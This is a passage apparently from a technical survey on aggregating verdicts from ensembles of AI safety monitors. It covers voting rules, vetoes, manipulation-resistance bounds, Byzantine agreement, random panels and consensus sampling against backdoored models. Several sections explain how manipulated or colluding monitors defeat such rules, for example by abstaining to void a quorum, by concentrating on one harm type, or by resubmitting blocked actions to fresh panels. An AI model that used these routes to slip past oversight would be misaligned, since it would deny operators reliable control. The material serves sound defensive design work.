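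A better counting rule cannot remove the conflict altogether. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List, 2005) describes a theorem that List and Philip Pettit published in 2002 about groups that judge logically connected statements, such as the two conditions and the conclusion above. According to the theorem, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it must accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all members equal weight, and settle every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.

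The operator has to relax one of these requirements. If the operator drops only the requirement of equal weight, the remaining procedures all let one fixed monitor decide everything. It is more useful to treat the statements differently, by voting on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from the results. But the outcome then depends on which statements the operator designates as conditions. With the votes in the table, an operator could use as conditions the majority's views that the command is unauthorised and that the system should not block it. These imply that the command is not destructive, although two of the three monitors judged that it was.

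List also describes a "distributed" procedure, in which members specialise and vote only on their own condition. This suits monitors with different remits, such as one that checks permission records and another that predicts what the command will do to the files. If each is right 90% of the time, the pair blocks 81% of commands that are both unauthorised and destructive, slightly more than the three general monitors do with six judgments. But either specialist can let a dangerous command through by wrongly judging that its condition isn't met.

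### Quota rules when monitors skip some questions

List and Pettit's theorem assumes that everyone judges every statement. *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (Terzopoulou, 2020) allows voters to abstain on some statements. A quota rule accepts a statement when its support reaches a threshold. The threshold can apply to the number of supporters or to their lead over opponents, and it can be fixed or vary with the number of votes cast.

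These choices give four definitions but only three classes of rule, because counting flags and counting their lead are equivalent if the threshold can vary. With six votes cast, for example, four flags and a lead of two are the same requirement. The two methods differ when the threshold is fixed. A quota of five flags accepts 5–1 but rejects 4–0, whereas any rule with a fixed lead that accepts 5–1 must also accept 4–0.

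Terzopoulou proves which properties characterise each class. A rule belongs to a class exactly when it has all the properties listed in that row.

| Class of rule | Example for nine monitors | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of flags | Five flags | Anonymity, monotonicity, independence |
| Fixed lead | Relative majority | Anonymity, monotonicity, weak independence, cancellation |
| Threshold varies with votes cast | Two thirds of those voting | Anonymity, weak monotonicity, weak independence |

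Anonymity means that exchanging two monitors' verdicts does not change the result. Monotonicity is defined as in the previous section, and the weak version requires it only when a monitor switches directly between clear and flag. Under independence, the decision to block depends only on which monitors flag the action, so a clear and an abstention are interchangeable. Under weak independence, the decision can also depend on which monitors clear the action, but neither version lets verdicts on other statements affect the result. Cancellation means that replacing two monitors' abstentions with one flag and one clear does not change the result.

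An operator can test these properties against the evidence. Suppose that every monitor raises false alarms on 10% of harmless actions, misses 10% of harmful ones, and abstains only for reasons unrelated to harm. If the monitors' errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of harm by nine and each clear divides them by nine. One flag and one clear then cancel, and the best rule treats an action as harmful when flags outnumber clears by at least a fixed number. If one action in a thousand is harmful, that number is two when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and four when the two errors are equally bad. However, if abstentions are weak evidence of harm, two abstentions are more suspicious than one flag and one clear, so cancellation is the wrong requirement.

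Terzopoulou also studies when a voter can benefit from misreporting a view, for example by abstaining. She proves that under a quota rule this is impossible exactly when the rule is monotone. The participation quorum from the previous section is not monotone. "Two thirds of those voting" is monotone, because an extra flag never undoes a block and an extra clear never causes one. It also satisfies the conditions for monotonicity in her own lemma. Its threshold varies with the number of votes cast, so her further claim that only rules with fixed thresholds are monotone is too strong.

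This kind of immunity protects against tactical voting by someone with an honest view, but it doesn't limit the damage from a manipulated monitor, which can flag or clear whatever the adversary wants. Under a relative majority, which is immune in Terzopoulou's sense, one false clear can cancel the biosecurity monitor's flag.

Abstentions make the discursive dilemma easier to produce. Suppose four monitors apply the "unauthorised and destructive" policy by relative majority. Two classify a command as unauthorised and abstain on everything else. A third classifies it as authorised and votes against blocking it, but abstains on whether it is destructive. The fourth classifies it as destructive and abstains on everything else. By relative majority, the command is unauthorised (2–1) and destructive (1–0), but should not be blocked (1–0). When no monitor abstains, majority verdicts can contradict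 each other only if three or more statements conflict jointly, as they do here. Terzopoulou shows that with abstentions, a relative majority can even accept two statements that exclude each other.

High fixed quotas prevent such contradictions. A consistent monitor can assert at most two of the three statements "unauthorised", "destructive" and "do not block", so nine monitors can make at most 18 assertions. If each statement needs seven votes, all three cannot be accepted, because that would take 21. But in many cases no statement will then reach its quota. Terzopoulou proves that fixed quotas on the number of votes can guarantee an answer to every question only if, for each question, one of the two answers is accepted whatever the voters say. A useful fixed-quota rule therefore needs a separate default for undecided cases.

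### Vetoes that block and vetoes that release

All the rules in Terzopoulou's table treat monitors alike. A veto gives one monitor more power than the others. A blocking veto lets its holder stop an action that every other monitor clears, while a releasing veto lets its holder allow an action that every other monitor flags. A person who can approve any action that the monitors have blocked holds a releasing veto.

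Suppose that a group of monitors raises false alarms on 2% of harmless actions and misses 10% of harmful ones. The operator adds a veto holder that raises false alarms on 1%, misses 20% and never abstains. If the holder's errors are independent of the group's, the rates are as follows:

| | Group alone | With a blocking veto | With a releasing veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2% | 3% | 0.02% |
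| Misses | 10% | 2% | 28% |
| False alarms if the holder flags everything | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Misses if the holder clears everything | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A blocking veto reduces misses but makes false alarms more common, because either the group or the veto holder can block an action. A releasing veto has the opposite effect, because the system blocks an action only if both object to it.

The last two rows show the worst a faulty veto holder can do. The holder of a blocking veto can stop all work, which the operator will soon notice. It cannot release anything the group would block, so it adds no misses. The holder of a releasing veto can let every harmful action through, and the operator may notice only after the damage. A releasing veto therefore needs a much more trustworthy holder when misses are very harmful.

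Some designs create vetoes implicitly. If each harm type has one monitor and any flag blocks the action, every monitor holds a blocking veto. Ten such vetoes produce the 9.6% false-alarm rate above. If the policy requires two conditions to block an action and each condition has one specialist, both specialists hold releasing vetoes. A minority veto, which requires flags from several monitors but fewer than half, limits the power of any one monitor.

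If an action needs everyone's approval, each member can veto it but cannot express a milder doubt. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes letting each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if at least k members consent and nobody vetoes it. In the paper's example, three people decide on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each receives a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. Under unanimity, people whose signal suggests the reform is bad hesitate to veto it, but under the new rule they can dissent without blocking it on their own. Bouton and colleagues report that, relative to the best possible use of the three signals, the group makes the right decision about 88% of the time under unanimity and always under their rule with k = 2. Measured against whether the reform is actually good, the group is right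 about 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% under the new rule.

The result assumes that voters act strategically, which most monitors don't, but the extra option could still help. A monitor that judges an action probably safe could register its doubt without stopping the action, and keep the veto for clear cases. The analogy fails for members who always veto. In the model, the rule respects their vetoes because they have a private interest in the status quo and a right to protect it, whereas a monitor that flags everything has no such right. Bouton and colleagues also suggest a version that stops a proposal only if the number of vetoes exceeds a set limit, which would let an operator tolerate a few faulty monitors.

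### How the UN and the EU count a veto holder's silence

A veto rule also has to specify what happens when the holder abstains. The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent. According to the United Nations' *Voting system*, a decision on a substantive matter requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the rule, read literally, would make it one. In April 1946, the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, after noting that a vote against would prevent its adoption, and the resolution passed. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971, as Sievers and Daws (2020) recount in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*.

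The Council has often relied on this reading. Bouton and colleagues cite a count of 300 resolutions, over 28% of the total, that passed from 1946 to 1997 without the explicit support of all five permanent members. They found 52 more from 1998 to 2015. In 1973, resolution 344 passed with ten votes, none of them from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

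In the UN Security Council, a permanent member's abstention does not veto a resolution, but it has the same effect as a vote against when counting towards the nine votes in favour that the resolution needs. If all five permanent members abstain, nine of the ten elected members must vote in favour.

Members can also decline to take part in a vote. China did so 73 times in the ten years after the People's Republic took the seat in 1971, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice. Some permanent members have used non-participation to signal firm opposition without blocking a resolution. Someone who saw only the vote count could not tell such opposition from indifference.

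The Council of the European Union has two main voting rules, and they treat abstentions differently. Ministers adopt about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population. An abstention under this rule counts as a vote against (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). Sensitive matters, such as EU membership and most foreign policy, require unanimity. Each state then has a veto, but an abstention does not block the decision (Council of the EU, *Unanimity*).

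Suppose 14 states vote for a proposal, 13 abstain and none vote against. The proposal passes under unanimity but fails under qualified majority, where it is one state short. Unanimity is easier to satisfy here, even though it seems stricter, because only a vote against can defeat the proposal under that rule.

Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a state that abstains on a unanimous foreign policy decision can make a formal declaration. It then need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union. The decision fails if the states making such declarations are at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, that requires at least nine states.

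An operator could copy this arrangement by letting an action run despite a few abstentions but holding it if too many monitors report that they could not reach a judgment. Copying the rule that a veto holder's silence never blocks would be riskier, because a government that abstains has usually considered the proposal and chosen not to stop it, while a monitor may return nothing because it has crashed or an adversary has disabled it. If the biosecurity monitor holds a veto and its silence counts as consent, an attacker can get a dangerous order through by disabling that monitor.

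The opposite rule, which holds every action until the biosecurity monitor clears it, would stop nearly all ordinary work because the monitor abstains on it. The operator could instead require clearance only for actions within the monitor's remit. A router or a fixed list of action types would have to identify those actions, and an attacker who could make a DNA order look like an ordinary purchase would avoid the veto.

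## Mathematical results on manipulated and colluding monitors

An adversary who controls a monitor can choose its verdict, whereas one who disables it can only silence it. Suppose that an adversary controls f of n monitors and that a of the honest ones abstain. (Here f now counts manipulated monitors, as is usual in distributed computing, rather than flags.) Assume for now that every honest monitor that votes is right. The adversary knows the rule for combining verdicts and coordinates the f monitors perfectly, so the results also cover f monitors that collude without an outside adversary.

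The number of compromised monitors matters here, not the number of attackers. If one company supplies four of nine monitors, an attacker who breaks into that company may control all four.

### How many monitors an ensemble needs

Take a fixed quota that blocks an action when at least k monitors flag it. If the action is harmless, only manipulated monitors flag it, so the rule avoids a false alarm when k is at least f + 1. If the action is harmful, the n − f − a honest monitors that vote all flag it and the manipulated ones do not, so the rule avoids a miss when k is at most n − f − a. The quota therefore has to satisfy

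f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f − a,

which is possible only if

n ≥ 2f + a + 1.

With nine monitors, two of them manipulated, the quota must lie between 3 and 7 − a, where a is the number of honest monitors that abstain. A quota of five works as long as at most two honest monitors abstain. If three abstain, only four honest monitors are left to flag a harmful action, and the action runs. A quota of three still works when four honest monitors abstain.

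A relative majority blocks a harmful action if the honest votes outnumber the manipulated ones, that is, if n − f − a > f. This is the same bound, and the operator can reach it without knowing f or a. The best fixed quota, f + 1, does not depend on a either, but the operator has to guess f correctly. If the quota is three, an adversary who controls three monitors can block every action.

No rule can do better unless the operator knows that the adversary cannot control certain monitors. Suppose that two monitors flag an action, two clear it and five abstain, and that the adversary controls two of the nine. The action may be harmful and the manipulated monitors cleared it, or it may be harmless and they flagged it. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one.

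For each rule, the table shows how many of nine monitors an adversary can manipulate without causing a false alarm or a miss. A dash means the rule misses harmful actions even without an adversary.

| Honest monitors that abstain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative majority | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds of those voting | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
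| Fixed quota of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Fixed quota of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that, of n monitors, f are manipulated and vote the wrong way, a are honest but abstain, and the rest vote correctly. The right votes then lead by n − 2f − a. Each honest abstention reduces the lead by one, while each manipulated monitor reduces it by two, because it removes a right vote and adds a wrong one. The same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats a bit n times, the receiver can recover it from f altered and a lost copies when n is at least 2f + a + 1. An honest monitor that votes wrongly also reduces the lead by two, so errors that honest monitors share can also eliminate the lead.

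### What happens beyond the bound

When too many honest monitors abstain, the rules fail in different ways. Suppose the adversary controls two of nine monitors and six of the seven honest ones abstain. Under a relative majority, the two manipulated monitors outvote the remaining honest one, so the adversary can let a harmful action run or block a harmless one. Under a quota of three flags, two monitors can never block a harmless action, however many others abstain. But a harmful action gets only one flag, so it runs by default.

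Falling back on the default helps only if the default is not what the adversary wants. An operator who mainly fears that an adversary will get a harmful action through should require a minimum number of clears. If an action needs clears from three of nine monitors to run, two manipulated monitors can never release a harmful action by themselves. But they can stop a harmless one when five or more honest monitors abstain. Even with no adversary, the system holds a harmless action if seven monitors abstain because it is outside their remits.

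A quota of three clears on its own would let an action run even if six monitors flagged it. The operator can fix this by also requiring clears to outnumber flags. The combined rule still meets the bound, because if n is at least 2f + a + 1, a harmless action gets at least f + 1 honest clears and at most f false flags.

Vaidya (1993), in *Degradable Agreement with Hybrid Faults*, studied a similar fallback in networks where one computer sends a value to several others and some of the computers are faulty. If the number of faults is within a first limit, all the working computers agree on the same value. Between that limit and a second, higher one, each holds either that value or a recognisable default. The computers decide by voting, leaving missing values out of the count and accepting the leading value only if its lead is large enough.

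In an example with six computers, Vaidya assumes that a fifth of all faults are arbitrary, meaning that a faulty computer may send anything, including different values to different recipients. Raising the required lead from one vote to two increases the probability that the system cannot guarantee full agreement from 67 to 374 in a million. But the probability that it cannot guarantee even the fallback drops from 67 to 2.5 in a million. If only one fault in a thousand is arbitrary and 98% are obvious failures, such as missing values, the larger lead raises both probabilities. Protection against manipulation therefore has a drawback, and it may not be worth having where manipulation is very unlikely. Vaidya also assumes that computers fail independently, but an adversary may take over several monitors at once.

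An operator of nine monitors could require a lead of three votes in either direction and refer all other cases to a person. With two manipulated monitors, this rule never decides wrongly, but it is guaranteed to decide correctly only if at most two honest monitors abstain. The combined rule above allows up to four such abstentions. The required lead protects better if the operator has underestimated the adversary. For example, if three monitors are manipulated and four honest ones abstain, a harmful action gets three clears and two flags, so it runs under the combined rule but goes to a person under the required lead.

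### Harm types with few monitors

If the operator holds a separate vote for each harm type, n is the number of monitors that cover that harm type. A vote with one monitor tolerates no manipulation or abstention. With two monitors, it tolerates one abstention but no manipulation. With three, it tolerates either one manipulated monitor or two abstentions. Tolerating one manipulated monitor and one abstention together requires four monitors, because with three the remaining votes would tie 1–1.

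Two monitors can still protect against one kind of error when one of them is manipulated. If one flag is enough to block an action, either monitor can block it alone, so a manipulated one can cause false alarms but not misses. If blocking takes two flags, either monitor can release the action alone, so a manipulated one can cause misses but not false alarms.

Holding a separate vote on each harm type also lets an adversary concentrate on one of them. Suppose thirty monitors cover ten harm types, three for each. An adversary who controls two monitors for the same harm type, less than 7% of the total, can release any action that is harmful only in that way. The adversary can also block any action, because a vote to flag on one harm type is enough to block it. A large total number of monitors therefore doesn't show that the system is secure.

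Pooling the thirty votes does not help. If the 27 monitors for other harm types abstain, as they should, the two manipulated specialists still outvote the third. Pooling also lets manipulated monitors vote outside their own harm type. If all three biosecurity monitors are honest and flag a dangerous order, three manipulated fraud monitors can produce a tie by clearing it, which they could not do if only the biosecurity monitors voted.

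### When silence does more than a false vote

Under a participation quorum, a manipulated monitor can sometimes achieve more by abstaining than by voting. Suppose that the adversary controls two of nine monitors, three honest ones abstain, and the remaining four flag a harmful action. A relative majority would block the action, since the bound requires only eight monitors in this case. With a participation quorum of five, the flags still win 4–2 if the two manipulated monitors vote to clear the action. But if they abstain, only four monitors have voted, so the vote is void and the action runs by default. Parties in legislatures use the same tactic when they walk out to deny a quorum.

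To withstand this, the honest votes must reach the quorum by themselves, so with a quorum of m votes, n − f − a must be at least m as well as greater than f. With a quorum of five and two manipulated monitors out of nine, the system can tolerate two honest abstentions instead of four. A quorum of f + 1 or less adds no further requirement, because the basic bound already guarantees that many honest votes. Changing the default so that a void vote holds the action doesn't solve the problem, since the manipulated monitors could then stop a harmless action that four honest monitors have cleared.

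Under a monotone rule, an adversary who wants an action to run never does better by abstaining than by clearing it, so an operator can test the rule against false votes alone. But monotone rules differ in how much evidence the adversary leaves behind. Under a fixed quota on flags, an abstention works as well as a clear, so a manipulated monitor never has to record a false verdict. Under a relative majority, one honest flag blocks an action if all the manipulated monitors abstain, so they have to record false clears to release it. A quota on clears also forces them to record false clears.

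### Omission and Byzantine faults in distributed computing

Computer scientists reached a similar bound for a different problem, called Byzantine agreement. In this problem, n computers each start with their own value and must agree on a common one by exchanging messages, although some of the computers are faulty. A computer with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending contradictory messages. A computer with an omission fault follows the protocol, but some of its messages get lost.

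Loss and Stern, in *Zombies and Ghosts*, give a protocol that works if

n > 2t + r + s,

where t computers are Byzantine, r fail to receive some messages and s fail to send some. Eldefrawy, Loss and Terner had already proved that no protocol can do better. If Byzantine computers correspond to manipulated monitors and send omissions to honest abstentions, and no computer has trouble receiving messages, this is the bound n ≥ 2f + a + 1. Kamp, Loss and colleagues, in *OmniBA*, cite an analogous result, n > 2t + c, for c computers that crash.

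These results depend on digital signatures, which let computers prove to one another who sent a message. An earlier protocol by Hauser, Maurer and Zikas works without signatures but requires n > 3t + r + s. With nine computers, two of them Byzantine, the earlier protocol tolerates two send omissions, while the protocol with signatures tolerates four.

An ensemble of monitors usually avoids this difficulty because one trusted program collects and counts all the verdicts. The monitors don't have to agree with one another, and a manipulated monitor cannot send different verdicts to different counters. If an operator doesn't trust any single program and has several machines count the verdicts, those machines have to solve the agreement problem.

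In Loss and Stern's protocol, computers check for their own omission faults. A computer that receives messages from fewer than n − t − s others must have missed one from a sound sender, so it stops sending and is called a "zombie". A "ghost" is a computer that detects that its own messages are not arriving. It also stops sending, but it keeps receiving messages and can still obtain the result. Similarly, a monitor that detects that part of its evidence is missing could abstain, which would reduce the correct verdict's lead by one vote, whereas a wrong verdict would reduce it by two.

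The protocol requires a lot of communication, because the amount grows with the fifth power of n. Kamp and colleagues reduce this to the square of n, as does *Optimal Byzantine Agreement in the Presence of Message Drops* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), whose protocol also covers computers that have trouble both sending and receiving.

In *The sleepy model of consensus*, Pass and Shi introduced a setting in which nobody knows how many participants will be online. As far as they knew, all standard protocols broke down in this setting, even if 99% of the computers online were honest. Likewise, a fixed quota of five flags can't be met when five of nine monitors abstain. Pass and Shi's own protocol needs only an honest majority among the computers online, just as a relative majority needs only an honest majority among the monitors that vote. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) study the case in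 which participants know the minimum number of honest computers online. An operator who knew the minimum number of honest monitors that would vote could safely set a fixed quota at or below that number, provided the quota was still above f.

A protocol that builds up a record over time can fail even if most participants are honest at every moment. Efron and Pitassi (2025), in *Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus*, explain that a computer coming back online has to work out from the record what happened in its absence, and that the dishonest computers online now may outnumber the honest ones that were online earlier. Their protocol handles arbitrary changes in participation, but only if dishonest computers do not share their secret keys and the protocol can use a cryptographic function that takes a known time to compute. A single vote on one action avoids these complications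 because only the monitors voting on that action matter.

### Honest monitors that are sometimes wrong

Real monitors make mistakes even when nobody manipulates them. Lago and colleagues allow for this in what they call the fixed-share model. An adversary controls a share α of a large pool of evaluators, and the system draws a panel from the pool at random. Manipulated evaluators always vote against the verdict that most honest ones favour, and each honest evaluator supports that verdict with probability h. A random member of the panel then supports it with probability (1 − α)h. For the honest verdict to have a majority in the pool, this must exceed one half, so

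h > 1 / (2(1 − α)).

If the adversary controls 20% of the pool, more than 62.5% of the honest evaluators must favour the verdict. At 10% the requirement is 55.6%, and at 40% it is 83.3%. At 50%, the honest evaluators cannot win even if they are unanimous.

A larger panel helps only above this threshold. If the adversary controls 20% of the pool and each honest monitor is right 70% of the time, a panel of nine reaches the right verdict 64% of the time, compared with 90% without manipulation. A panel of 101 reaches it about 89% of the time. If the honest monitors are right only 60% of the time, the panel of nine is right 45% of the time and the panel of 101 only about 34%.

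Lago and colleagues consider only yes-or-no votes, but abstentions fit easily into the same model. Under a relative majority, let r be the share of honest monitors that vote correctly and w the share that vote wrongly, while the rest abstain. The right verdict leads in the pool if (1 − α)(r − w) > α, or

r − w > α / (1 − α).

If 20% of the monitors are manipulated, the others' right votes must lead their wrong votes by more than 25 percentage points. Monitors that always vote and are right 62.5% of the time are exactly at this limit, as are monitors that are right 30% of the time, wrong 5% of the time and abstain otherwise. Frequent abstention can therefore leave a panel as exposed to manipulation as frequent error does, even if the monitors are nearly always right when they vote.

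The damage the adversary can do also depends on when it chooses its monitors. Suppose again that honest monitors are right 70% of the time and that the adversary controls two votes on a panel of nine. If it must pick two monitors before any of them votes, the panel reaches the right verdict 65% of the time, because at least five of the other seven must be right. If it can change any two votes after all nine are in, that falls to 46%, because at least seven of the nine must have been right. Lago and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the whole pool. If an adversary can replace 20% of the votes and picks only votes for the honest verdict, that verdict needs more than 70% support beforehand, rather than 62.5%.

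A few manipulated votes are unlikely to change the verdict in a clear case. In a pilot study, Lago and colleagues had language models vote on 50 hand-picked cases, with 40 votes on each. For 47 of the cases, a random panel of seven votes would reproduce the majority of the 40 at least 99% of the time. If an adversary changed two of the 40 votes in each case, 46 cases would still meet this standard, and 44 would if it changed four. The cases were not a random sample, so the result is little evidence of how often real decisions are this clear.

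All these calculations measure whether a panel reaches the same verdict as its honest evaluators, which is correct only if most of those evaluators are correct. Lago and colleagues, who work for a company that develops a network with such panels, stress that no single percentage of manipulated participants is safe for every task.

### Drawing the panel at random

Random selection makes it harder for an adversary to concentrate its monitors on one vote. This example uses the same thirty monitors, but each can now judge every type of harm. If the operator permanently assigns three monitors to each vote, an adversary that controls two of the three always wins that vote. If the operator instead draws three of the thirty at random for each action, both manipulated monitors are on the panel only 0.7% of the time.

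The protection disappears if the adversary can predict the draw or take over monitors after it. It also weakens if an agent can resubmit a blocked action to a new panel. After 100 independent draws, the probability that both manipulated monitors have been drawn together at least once is about 50%. An operator can prevent this by keeping the first panel's decision for any repeated request. Random selection is also limited when monitors are specialists, because a panel of fraud and code monitors can't usefully judge a DNA order. The operator can draw only from the monitors that cover the relevant harm type, which may number only two or three.

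A panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict than to have a manipulated majority, because a few manipulated votes can combine with honest errors. If the adversary controls 20% of a large pool of monitors, it gets a majority on a panel of nine only 2% of the time. But if honest monitors are right 70% of the time, the panel reaches the wrong verdict 36% of the time. To reduce that risk to 1%, even a panel of 1,537, the largest that Lago and colleagues consider, needs honest monitors that are right about 66% of the time.

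### Consensus sampling

A vote among monitors cannot stop a harm that none of them can detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harms that may be impossible to find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text or a vulnerability planted in code. Its method therefore combines the models that generate an output rather than monitors that review it. Of n models, s are safe, meaning very unlikely to produce an unsafe output, but nobody knows which ones.

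The argument starts by taking the median of the probabilities that the n models assign to each possible output, then rescaling the medians so that they add up to one. If more than half of the models are safe, each median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models assign to that output, so manipulated models cannot raise it above the highest. Taking the median of suspicion scores limits the effect of extreme scores for a similar reason.

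Rescaling can increase the risk if the safe models rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues measure the safe models' agreement by the overlap Δ, which is the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to each output. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. The probability of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by Δ. For example, if two of three models are safe, each with a risk of one in a million, and their overlap is 0.2, the probability of an unsafe output is at most one in 100,000.

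There is no efficient way to sample from the median distribution, and the operator cannot calculate the overlap without knowing which models are safe. The researchers' algorithm, consensus sampling, avoids both problems:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and generate an output with it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models assigns to this output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all n.
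4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

Suppose a manipulated model assigns a probability of 30% to an unsafe output, and two safe models each assign it a probability of one in a million. If the manipulated model proposes this output, the algorithm accepts it about once in 100,000 times. If all three models assign an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it.

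In any one attempt, the probability of returning an unsafe output is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R attempts, it is at most R times that average. This bound holds however the other models behave, and the operator does not have to define what counts as unsafe. It is most useful against rare harms. If the s safest models each had a 10% risk, the bound would reach 100% at ten attempts and guarantee nothing.

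A larger R makes the algorithm less likely to abstain. In the example with three models and an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. With R = 20, the probability of abstaining is at most 12% and the risk is at most 20 in a million. With R = 50, these bounds are 0.5% and 50 in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce the probability of abstaining without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

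The risk bound holds even without a safe majority, as long as the operator sets s no higher than the number of safe models. The guarantee against constant abstention does require a safe majority, because if at least half of the models are manipulated, they can make the algorithm always abstain by assigning a probability of zero to everything the safe models propose. As with a quota on clears, the algorithm falls back on its default when too many participants are manipulated, so an adversary can stop the work but cannot choose the output.

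Even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer, so the algorithm might abstain on nearly every long answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the final output with hints from larger ones, but leave this mostly to future work. The method also needs access to the models' true output probabilities. Its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over repeated use, and it does not cover harms that arise only from several interactions together.

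Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than against jailbreaks. A backdoor defeats the guarantee only if an adversary has planted it in more than n − s models. A single jailbreak often works on many models from different developers, and if it works on every model in the group, consensus sampling offers no protection.

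## Models, experiments and records of strategic abstention by human voters

The bounds in the previous section assume that an honest monitor that abstains would otherwise have voted correctly, so each honest abstention brings the panel closer to a wrong decision. If the monitor would only have guessed, the panel may do better without its vote. Economists have studied this possibility in people, who often abstain even when voting takes no extra effort. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment listed first on the same ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) use this case in *The Swing Voter's Curse* to introduce a theory of why people without strong information leave a decision to others.

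### The swing voter's curse

Suppose three voters have to choose between the status quo and a reform. All three want whichever option is better, and all initially believe there is a 90% chance that the status quo is better. One then learns for certain which option is better, while the other two learn nothing.

If both uninformed voters follow their belief and vote for the status quo, they outvote the informed voter whenever the reform is better, so the group is wrong 10% of the time. If one of them abstains, the vote in those cases is tied 1–1 and a coin toss decides it, so the group is wrong 5% of the time. If both abstain, the informed voter decides alone and the group is always right.

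An uninformed voter who is 90% sure that the status quo is better should still abstain, because a vote matters only if it changes the result, and this voter's would do so only when it was wrong. Suppose that the other uninformed voter abstains. If the informed voter has chosen the status quo, another vote for it changes nothing. If the informed voter has chosen the reform, a vote for the status quo does affect the result, but in that case the reform is certainly better.

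Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder learns by winning that everyone else thought the item was worth less. An uninformed voter who abstains leaves the decision to whoever is informed, without needing to know who that is. The two uninformed voters could also cancel each other out by voting for opposite sides, but they would have to agree beforehand who takes which.

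The full model adds partisans, who prefer one side whatever the facts are, and makes voters uncertain how many people of each kind there are. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed, nonpartisan voter who is indifferent between voting for one side and voting for the other does strictly better by abstaining. They also prove that large elections almost always produce the result a fully informed electorate would have chosen, even if most voters are uninformed.

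### A laboratory test

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory on 56 Princeton students, who voted in groups of seven over 30 rounds. In each round, the experimenters chose one of two jars at random. Both jars held six white balls and two coloured ones, which were red in jar 1 and yellow in jar 2. Each student privately drew one ball, so on average a quarter of them drew a coloured ball and knew which jar it came from. The rest drew white balls and learned nothing. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, and each earned 80 cents if the majority chose the right jar and 5 cents if it did not. In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for jar 1, whichever jar was in use.

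The informed students voted for the right jar in all 422 cases. The table shows what the uninformed students did, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

| Computer votes for jar 1 | Jars equally likely: abstained | Jars equally likely: voted for jar 2 | Jar 1 likelier (5/9): abstained | Jar 1 likelier (5/9): voted for jar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% (100%) | 8% (0%) | 73% (100%) | 7% (0%) |
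| 2 | 51% (64%) | 43% (36%) | 63% (67%) | 30% (33%) |
| 4 | 19% (24%) | 77% (76%) | 38% (27%) | 58% (73%) |

Most uninformed students abstained when the computer cast no votes, but when it voted for jar 1, many voted for jar 2 to cancel out its votes. This was sensible because, if the computer casts four votes for jar 1 and every uninformed student abstains, jar 2 wins outright only if at least five of the seven students are informed, which happens 1.3% of the time.

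A simpler theory is that people vote when they feel confident and otherwise abstain. It predicts that when jar 1 is more likely, any uninformed student who votes will choose jar 1. But 58% chose jar 2 when the computer had cast four votes for jar 1. The simpler theory does better in the rounds without computer votes, where 20% of uninformed students voted for jar 1 because it was slightly more likely. Most of these votes came from one of the two sessions that used those odds.

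Even a few uninformed votes made groups less accurate. When there were no computer votes and exactly one student in the group was informed, the group should always have been right, but it was right only 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% of the time when jar 1 was more likely. These rates come from few groups, but Battaglini and colleagues found both shortfalls statistically significant.

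### Voters who know a little

Real voters and monitors are rarely either perfectly informed or completely ignorant. In the model of McMurray (2009), in *Information and Voting*, each person is right with a probability q that can lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. People know their own q and how q varies in the population. McMurray proves that in equilibrium people vote if their q is above a threshold and abstain if it is below. If R is the expected number of right votes and W the expected number of wrong ones, the condition for voting in a large electorate works out as

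q / (1 − q) > √(R / W).

The left-hand side is the odds that the person is correct. The right-hand side is how much more often an extra wrong vote changes the result than an extra correct vote does. Either vote can change the result if the two sides are tied. Otherwise, a wrong vote can do so only when the correct side leads by one, and a correct vote only when that side trails by one. Since most votes are correct, a lead of one is more common than a deficit of one.

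If q is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the threshold is 71% and the best-informed 59% of people vote. Those who vote are right 85% of the time, so they cast 5.8 right votes for every wrong one. Someone at the threshold has odds of 2.4 to 1 of being right, and 2.4 is the square root of 5.8.

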